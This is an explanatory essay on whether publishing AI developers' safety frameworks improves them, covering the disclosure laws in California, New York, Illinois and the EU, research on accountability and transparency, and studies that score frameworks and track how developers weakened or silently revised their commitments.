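# Does publishing AI safety plans improve them, or only open them to outside scrutiny?

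## What is a safety plan, and who has to publish one?

An AI safety plan is a document in which an AI developer or a government sets out how it will prevent, detect or respond to severe harm from AI models. Such harm includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision, or a model running outside its developer's control. Companies began to publish these plans in 2023. California law has required the largest developers to publish them since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Other plans, including some government plans, remain partly or wholly secret.

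People who argue for publication often don't separate the claim that outsiders can check a published plan from the claim that this checking improves the plan. The first is nearly true by definition, but the second depends on how authors behave once they have readers, and it could easily be false.

### The three kinds of plan

Most of the public argument concerns safety frameworks, the standing documents in which developers set out how they will find, judge and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most, the precautions depend on what a model can do. The developer describes a capability that would make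 a model dangerous (a "capability threshold") and tests its models for it. If a model comes close, the developer promises to restrict what users can get it to do and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. If those measures fall short, many frameworks commit the developer to hold back the release or stop developing the model.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the edition METR quoted in December 2025, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently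 minimized" the risks. The threshold is fairly definite, but the commitment is looser because OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

Not every framework has all these parts. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks deal largely with risks in particular domains, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination, rather than only with catastrophic risks.

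An emergency plan records who does what if a serious incident happens despite the safety framework, including who may cut off access to a model, whom the company must call, and which agency takes charge. Developers and governments both need one. The American state laws described below require a framework to cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a published framework should contain at least an outline of the company's emergency plan. The full version, with phone numbers and decision rights, can stay internal. California may soon require more. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's office set out recommendations that would require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

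Governments also write procedures for testing AI models. These specify which models officials examine and when, what they test for, and what happens if a model does badly. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models (the most capable models of the day). The US has not published its framework for testing models.

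Developers' frameworks have the longest public history of the three. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Four more joined later. An early edition of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows eleven signatories with a published framework and seven without: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were hard to classify because IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. NVIDIA later published a framework, and by December 2025, nineteen months after the summit, METR counted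 twelve of the twenty signatories as having done so. The commitments were voluntary and carried no fines for failing to publish.

### Degrees of disclosure

Calling a plan "public" doesn't tell readers how much of it the author has disclosed. If the author discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a plan exists. If the author confirms only that it exists, outsiders still cannot judge it, but a legislator or journalist at least knows what to ask for.

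In partial publication, readers get a summary or a redacted text while the full plan stays with its author or a regulator. Whoever writes a summary chooses what goes in, and readers can't see what was left out. If the summary doesn't mention an escalation procedure, they can't tell whether the plan has one. A redacted text is better in this respect because it shows where the gaps are, and the author may have to give a reason for each.

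Publishing the full text discloses more than these do, and publishing it with a record of changes discloses more still. The best such record is a redline, a marked-up copy showing every change of wording between two versions. Readers need the old wording to recognize a material change, meaning a revision that alters what the plan commits its author to do. Suppose a developer promises tests every three months, and the next edition of its framework changes this to "regularly". Someone who reads only the new edition can't tell that the commitment has changed. The developer can describe its revisions in a covering note, but readers then depend on the note being complete.

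Different readers can also see different amounts of a plan. A regulator may hold the whole plan while the public gets a summary. In a confidential review, a regulator or an independent expert bound to secrecy examines a plan or evidence that the public cannot see.

### Plan quality and outside scrutiny

A safety plan can be better in three senses: it can be more specific and complete, more closely followed, or more effective at preventing harm. OpenAI's clause on novices and biological threats can illustrate all three. The clause is specific and complete if it defines a novice, names the test, and states who decides. OpenAI follows it if the company holds back any model that crosses the threshold until it has dealt with the risks. But the clause may not work even if OpenAI follows it exactly, because the company could still release a model that helps someone make a weapon if the test missed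 the capability or the safeguards failed.

A careful reader can determine how specific a plan is from its full text. Checking whether the developer follows the plan requires test results, dates and details of internal decisions, very little of which appears in a framework. Whether the plan works may stay unknown until someone runs a realistic exercise or a real incident occurs.

Outside scrutiny is the examination of a plan by people who neither wrote it nor answer to its author. For scrutiny to improve a plan, a reader has to notice a fault and point it out, and the author has to have some reason to care and then change the text in the right direction. The change matters in practice only if the company's conduct changes too. A plan can also improve without outside scrutiny, as when a company's own staff run a drill, find that nobody knows who can shut a model down, and correct the plan.

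METR's comparison helps outsiders find gaps in the published frameworks, but only the developers can fill them. METR says that it collects the frameworks in the hope of "more dialogue, comparison, and critique", and that listing a document is no endorsement of it. Its table shows that four of the twelve developers (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) stated no conditions for halting development, which would have been hard to establish if the frameworks were secret. Publication also lets readers notice that xAI's framework, in the passage METR quotes, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", but only xAI could change "may" to "will".

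### The duties in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made the voluntary practice a legal duty from January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the AGORA document archive). These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, implement, comply with and "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response and risks from the company's internal use of its models.

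The law requires developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. A developer is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the state Attorney General can sue. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a single fine is unlikely to deter a company, though fines could add up and a public lawsuit would also hurt it.

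SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified text and a justification within 30 days, so the public may not learn of a change until a month after it is made. The act does not define "material", which leaves the developer to make the first judgement about which changes need explaining. It also does not require the developer to publish a redline or keep the old version online. SB 53 therefore requires more disclosure than the full text alone, but less than the full text with a record of changes.

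A developer may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Trade secrets, a commercial reason for redaction, have the same standing as the security reasons.

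Besides the framework, the law requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers' reports include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An ordinary reader can learn more from these reports about whether a developer is following its plan than from anything else the law requires, although the developer writes the summaries itself.

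California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives other documents in confidence. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations to the Attorney General. None of these reports is open to requests under the state's public records law. The legislature said they could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information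 about incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind this arrangement. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then check their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be, among other choices about putting the law into practice. This choice matters because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, and those descriptions could vary widely in length.

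In 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws that concern AI auditors rather than what developers publish. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The law firm WilmerHale treats the two laws together as a state-recognized auditing framework in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Recommendations the governor released that November go further. The state would set baseline standards itself, and independent testing would be mandatory throughout training, development and deployment. These were still proposals when he announced them.

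New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original version was stricter. The Governor signed it in December 2025 and then signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million (previously $10 million), and each later one up to $3 million (previously $30 million). It also added California's $500 million revenue test. The amended text, in the bill published by the New York State Senate, has the same 30-day rule for modifications and the same grounds for redaction as SB 53. However, it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer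 "handles" each subject, which is the closest either law comes to a general standard of specificity. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, and large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners.

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, and Governor Pritzker signed it that July. The act takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins puts the start of both the framework duty and the audit duty at January 1, 2028. The framework rules and the penalties resemble New York's. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party of whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy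 of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The act exempts specified information from the state's Freedom of Information Act, according to the bill synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access to their safety framework. They have to publish only a summarized version, with removals to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. But the Code is more demanding than California's SB 53 about what goes into the framework. Measure 4.1, quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that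 the model has not yet reached, while SB 53 requires only a description of the thresholds that the developer uses. A company covered by both regimes must still publish the fuller text in California, unless it writes a separate framework for each.

| Rules | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Framework, with any redactions; justification of material modifications; transparency report for each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports; employees' reports |
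| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, plus a list of developers that have filed statements | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | The same documents as in California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Summarized framework, where necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks | Unredacted framework; full reports on each model |

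The right-hand column lists the unredacted framework only for Europe. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the redacted passages but not to routinely show them to the state. New York's new AI office may make rules that require developers to send it their frameworks, though the act does not specify that those copies must be unredacted. In Illinois, the auditor will be entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, while the state emergency agency and the Attorney General will receive a redacted copy of the audit report. A private firm paid by the developer will therefore read more of the plan than the officials who enforce the law. In California, unless there is an investigation or a lawsuit, officials can read the developer's reason for a redaction but, like the public, cannot check it.

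## How could publication make a plan better or worse?

State laws now require the largest developers to publish their frameworks. If publication improves a safety plan, it does so by changing the behaviour of the plan's authors, outside readers, a competitor's staff or a state attorney general. Such changes can also make the plan worse. There are four plausible ways for publication to improve a plan and three for it to do harm, and several can affect the same document at once.

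Suppose a developer's internal draft contains the sentence "we will pause if tests show danger". Colleagues may know what the company means, but outsiders can't, because the sentence doesn't specify what the company would pause (training, release, or its own employees' use of the model), which tests count, what result amounts to danger, or who decides.

### More careful authors

The prospect of publication might improve a plan before any outsider reads it. Its writers know that strangers will see the text, so they imagine objections, look for gaps and fill them. After this revision, a hypothetical clause might read, "We will stop training a model if it reaches the biology threshold in section 3. The head of safety decides whether it has."

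The argument's weak point is the assumption that authors who expect criticism will look for faults in their plans. They might instead work out what their critics want to hear, or prepare arguments for why the critics are wrong. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself to others "accountability". *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research to find out when accountability reduces errors of judgement, has no effect on them or makes them worse.

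*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that separates these reactions. The researchers asked 325 people, randomly assigned to different conditions, for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed that their answers were anonymous, while others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with a partner whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others afterwards. Coders rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A one-sided argument scored 1, and an argument that recognized two competing considerations scored about 3.

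Among people who had not yet taken a position, those expecting a partner whose views they didn't know averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for the anonymous group. But among people who had already taken a position, those expecting such a partner averaged 1.39, against 1.64 for the anonymous group, and spent their effort defending what they had already said. Participants who knew their partner's views and had not yet taken a position moved their stated opinions towards the partner's.

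The experiment measured how people thought about an issue for a few minutes, and complex thinking isn't always correct. Even the best group's average was low on the scale. Still, the reversal is directly relevant to safety frameworks. A company writing its first framework is in the favourable case because it has no published position to defend. By the third edition it has a record, critics and perhaps a reputation for caution, so it has more reason to defend its existing clauses. Tetlock and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

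Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. In his account, accountability helps when people respect their audience, don't know its views and have no past position to defend. AI developers will seldom meet all three conditions, because they have a fair idea of what safety researchers, investors and legislators would each like to read.

Professional experience may not protect against this. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, in which the participants were working staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, and could push them towards whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. A framework's authors may include researchers, lawyers and product managers, who answer to different people. They could settle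 on a clause that each of them can defend to their own side, even if different wording would work better.

### Corrections from readers

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes that the authors missed. A reader might notice that, under the plan, a company could stop training a dangerous model while its engineers kept using it. If the company accepted the criticism, it would change the clause to "We will stop training a model, and withdraw it from internal use, if it reaches the biology threshold."

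*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) makes the optimistic case for this route. It proposes that outsiders grade frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Grading could expose shortcomings, and companies that want to look responsible might then compete to fix them, especially if the grades are public and people regard them as legitimate. This argument about incentives comes without data on whether companies respond. The paper also acknowledges that its criteria include no sample commitments. A company could therefore learn that its pause clause is weak without learning what to write in its place.

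If publishing a plan fails to improve it, the most likely reason is that the author doesn't accept the criticism. Readers can usually object only after the company has published the plan and committed itself to it, and in the 1989 experiment people who had already committed themselves became more defensive. A developer could avoid some of this defensiveness by publishing a draft for comment before its executives have endorsed it.

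Readers can also find only the faults that show in the text. They can't tell that a biology test is unreliable unless the developer publishes enough about the test for someone to check it.

### Copying between developers

A company can also improve its plan by reading a competitor's. If a rival's framework lets an outside evaluator trigger a pause, employees who want the same rule at their own company can show their managers the example and point out that the rival is still in business. The clause might become: "We will stop training a model if our tests, or those of an independent evaluator, show that it has reached the biology threshold." Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, expect greater transparency to advance competition as well as accountability and public trust.

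But companies choose which clauses to copy. A stronger clause can delay a release, while a looser one carries little risk if the company that wrote it escaped criticism. Published frameworks show every developer the least that its competitors have promised without being criticized. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, mention a similar habit among mutual fund managers, who make much the same forecasts because they believe nobody can fire them all. Developers could likewise settle on a standard pause clause because it is the least likely to draw criticism, which would make their frameworks more alike but no better.

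A company can also copy wording from another company's published plan without having the means to carry it out. For example, a copied clause that calls for an independent evaluator is of no use to a developer that hasn't hired one.

### Enforcement of public promises

Once a promise is public, someone can hold the company to it. To make a breach of the invented clause provable, a lawyer would ask for a deadline and a written record: "We will stop training within 48 hours of a test result above the threshold, and will not resume until the board has approved this in writing." Even if the wording stays the same, the threat of a penalty can persuade the company to pause when it would otherwise have continued.

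For that to happen, the company has to break a definite promise, someone has to find out, someone with the power to penalize the company has to use it, and the penalty has to be large enough to matter to the company. Finding out is probably the hardest part, because the test results and the decision both stay inside the company. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a partial solution before California passed SB 53. Developers would have to certify that they were following their own frameworks, and lying about this would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. SB 53 now penalizes false statements of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, because they doubt that what companies choose to disclose is enough.

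A developer can also change a promise to avoid breaking it. A company that expected its next model to fail the biology test could first rewrite the clause requiring a pause. Under SB 53, it would have to explain the change publicly, but it would not have to pause.

### Vague clauses

The prospect of enforcement also gives a company a reason to promise less. If its plan says "we will stop training within 48 hours," the Attorney General could one day quote that in a complaint. The company's lawyers might therefore suggest "we may pause development where we consider this appropriate in light of the overall evidence," a promise the company could not break whatever its tests showed.

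Caution about liability can make the wording of a published plan vaguer. The passage in xAI's framework about procedures that the company "may utilize" is consistent with this, but nobody outside xAI can tell whether an unpublished version would have been firmer. Companies also have honest reasons to avoid precision. A developer that doesn't yet know which test result signals danger would have to invent any number it put in the plan, and might then feel bound by it after better evidence arrived.

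The strength of this effect depends on the law. A rule that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum for what a company must promise favours the company that promises least. New York's requirement for detail works against this, if officials are willing to reject vague frameworks. A developer can also publish a firm clause, receive praise for it, and quietly weaken the clause in a later edition. Tetlock describes a similar pattern in individuals, the "elastic-band shift", in which people move towards their audience's views and return to their own when the audience leaves.

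### Symbolic plans

A specific clause can be just as empty. Suppose the developer publishes this version: "On detecting danger, the Safety Council will activate a four-stage pause protocol within 24 hours." It states who will act and when, but the council has never met, and the engineers who run the training computers have never heard of the protocol.

The sociologist Lee Clarke called plans of this kind "fantasy documents" in his book *Mission Improbable* (1999), which looks at plans for large oil spills, evacuations around nuclear power stations and civil defence in a nuclear war. Organizations had little or no experience of these disasters, but they wrote detailed plans because the public and its representatives wanted to know that somebody was in control. Clarke argued that such plans serve mainly to persuade. The people who write them may still believe that the response would go as they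 describe.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a related problem in a 1977 paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organizations often adopt formal rules and offices because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them. Following those rules would sometimes get in the way of the work, so organizations let the work depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Outsiders see the formal structure and assume the work follows it.

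A fantasy document would fail even if everyone followed it, because nobody knows how to do what it describes, whereas a decoupled plan might work but isn't followed. An AI developer's pause protocol could have either problem. It could rely on tests that can't detect the danger, or the tests could be good but managers could ignore the results when a release date is close.

Publication encourages both kinds of symbolic plan by giving the company an audience that can judge the plan's text but not what the company does. In a chapter on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers discuss how checking whether analysts followed a sound procedure ("process accountability") can degenerate into "Potemkin-village facades" that keep critics away, and can use up effort that the analysts should have spent on their subject. The usual corrective is to judge analysts partly on whether they turned out to be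 right, but people can manipulate results too. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services they had not yet received.

Safety frameworks are harder to judge by results than intelligence forecasts. The disasters they are meant to prevent are rare, so a developer with a useless pause clause may for years have the same record as one with an excellent clause. Drills and minor incidents can provide some of the missing evidence, as long as the company doesn't choose only the drills it expects to pass.

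### Frank discussion moves off the page

People may also stop writing down their doubts if they think the public will read them. An engineer who believes the company's tests would miss a dangerous capability might mention it over lunch instead of in a memo, or keep quiet. The people responsible for the plan then never deal with the problem, and the published clause remains "we will pause if tests show danger", even if the engineer is right that the tests would miss it.

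The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held typed transcripts of their past meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to release these five years after each meeting, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would be afraid to try out half-formed ideas.

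Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used the surprise as a natural experiment. They compared what the 19 members serving at the time said in the four years before and the four years after the discovery. At each meeting, members first reviewed the economy, which they had prepared for in advance, and then discussed interest rates in response to a proposal from Greenspan. After the change, members used 45% more numbers in the interest-rate discussion. They also made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions but spoke more words in total, so the discussion became a series of longer and more technical speeches.

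Publication may not explain all of this. The economy changed over those eight years, and the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more.

Publication changed how newer members behaved, for better and for worse. Compared with the veterans, they began to use more numbers and raise a wider range of topics in the review of the economy, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. In the interest-rate discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower set of topics and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, they found almost no such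 differences. The finding on disagreement is the weakest, because the effect was small (about 3.5% for members with 20 years' less experience) and lost statistical significance under a different version of the language model.

Hansen and colleagues then measured influence by how well the topics a member raised predicted what other members talked about later. Newer members gained influence after 1993, including over Greenspan, so the authors conclude that the extra preparation outweighed the lost candour. They add that this doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved. Talking about the same topics is also rather indirect evidence that other members had learned something useful.

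Transcripts don't record what people said outside the meetings. Greenspan visited the Washington-based governors one by one before meetings, and Hansen and colleagues can't rule out other private conversations. But their results became stronger when they left those governors out, so his visits probably don't explain the pattern.

The Federal Reserve published its deliberations, whereas AI laws require developers to publish only the resulting framework. AI companies should therefore lose less candour, except among staff who expect their emails to come out in a lawsuit or a leak. To limit the loss, a developer could follow the Bank of England's monetary policy committee, whose members debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read from prepared scripts on the second. The developer would let its staff argue in private, then publish the conclusions and the reasons for them.

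### What each route predicts

These routes would leave different traces in the published texts, in the companies' behaviour, or in both.

| Route | What the evidence should show if it is operating |
|---|---|
| More careful authors | Drafts become more specific before release, most of all in a company's first framework |
| Corrections from readers | Developers change the clauses that readers criticized, soon afterwards and in the direction the readers asked for |
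| Copying | Strong clauses appear at one developer and then spread to others |
| Enforcement | Companies keep definite promises more often where a penalty applies, even when this costs them a release date |
| Vague clauses | "Will" gives way to "may", and numbers disappear, especially once penalties take effect |
| Symbolic plans | Frameworks grow longer and more detailed, while drills, audits and incidents show that staff don't follow them or that the measures fail |
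| Discussion off the page | The published text stays the same, and former employees or investigators later describe serious doubts that nobody wrote down |

A framework might gain detail with each edition because it has careful authors, good critics or a skilled public relations department. Only the company's conduct can distinguish public relations from the other two causes. The timing of changes also helps identify the cause. If a clause improves shortly after a reader criticizes it, that is better evidence that outside criticism led to the change than a general improvement over two years, during which the company's own staff were also learning.

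Developers would probably have revised their plans between 2023 and 2026 even if they had kept them secret, because their models became much more capable. A simple before-and-after comparison is therefore an unreliable measure of the effect of publication. Hansen and colleagues could use veteran committee members as a comparison group. The nearest equivalent for AI would be unpublished plans that the same developers wrote over the same period, which outsiders rarely see.

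## Have AI developers' published safety frameworks improved?

There is no clear sign that the frameworks have improved. Developers have added many commitments to them since 2023. But when developers changed an existing commitment, they usually weakened it, dropped it or moved it to another document. Several have also retreated from promises to pause.

### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, and took their criteria from a scheme that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One criterion is whether the developer states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack.

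A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It scored 0% if it didn't mention the subject, and 50% if it described a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The researchers weighted the criteria by importance, but gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

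Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

These percentages are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach, so comparing the developers with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the best clause any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If developers easily adopted each other's good clauses, the gap should be smaller, although many of them had been publishing frameworks for less than a year.

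The gap is widest in governance, where the composite would score 75% and the median developer scored 20%. Companies could borrow most of what they lack, such as risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, from banks or airlines. In risk analysis the composite reaches only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods a developer would need may not exist yet. Every developer scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a dedicated effort to find such risks, but the company later dropped that effort.

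The composite may overstate what one company could do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best clause came from a developer outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company whose models are less capable than the leaders' can easily make ambitious promises, because it is unlikely to have to act on them soon.

Stelling and colleagues also judged only the written commitments, so their scores measure how specific and complete a framework is, and are weak evidence of whether the developer follows it or whether it works. A developer that ignored a detailed framework would score higher than a careful developer with a sparse one. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A developer could also earn high marks for defining a capability threshold, even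 if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it.

### Clauses that became vaguer

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both companies lost marks on several criteria. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to having outside experts attack its safeguards as a test. By August, xAI promised only that it "may" give vetted outsiders or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, which became "we may notify".

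Google DeepMind made similar changes in version 3.0, published that September. In version 2.0, the threshold for models that speed up AI research was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates", without a number. It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". A new provision let the company consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed.

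Fear of liability could explain this wording, but the companies' lawyers would have had to act early, because both revisions came months before California could fine anyone for breaking a framework. Stelling and colleagues add that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Their examples also can't show how common weakening is, because the researchers chose changes that had lowered a score.

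### Counting every change

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, for a total of nineteen revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment.

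In this study, a commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the framework's next version, recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, and then searched that version for new commitments. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly the developer is bound, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count.

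Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. Three cases show how this worked:

- Meta's change log reports that the measure for a high-risk model "changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" Zhu coded this as announced, because a reader of the log would learn what had changed and in which direction.
- Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader learns that the interval changed but not that it doubled. Zhu coded this as partially announced.
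- OpenAI's first framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". In version 2 only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentions the difference. Zhu coded this as silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. It has a strict form, which treats partial announcements as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

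strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's revision of its safety framework from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in February 2026, contained 86 material changes. Zhu found that Anthropic had announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and not announced 27. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) was therefore 67%, and the share not announced at all (the lenient rate) was 31%. Anthropic wrote about 14,000 words on the revision but didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved commitments on security audits to a different document.

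| Revision | Existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated | Existing commitments strengthened | Commitments added | Silent revision rate (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% / 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% / 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% / 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% / 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% / 11% |
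| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% / 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% / 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% / 25% |
| xAI, four revisions in 2025 and 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

Developers published explanations with eight revisions, but those explanations omitted 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) on a strict reading and 118 (30%) on a lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, which never explained its revisions. Counting its 88 changes as omitted would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

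### More commitments, many of them looser

Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes the 173 new commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. A simple count that includes these gives 250 changes that added or strengthened a commitment (173 new and 77 strengthened), slightly more than the 230 that weakened, removed or relocated one.

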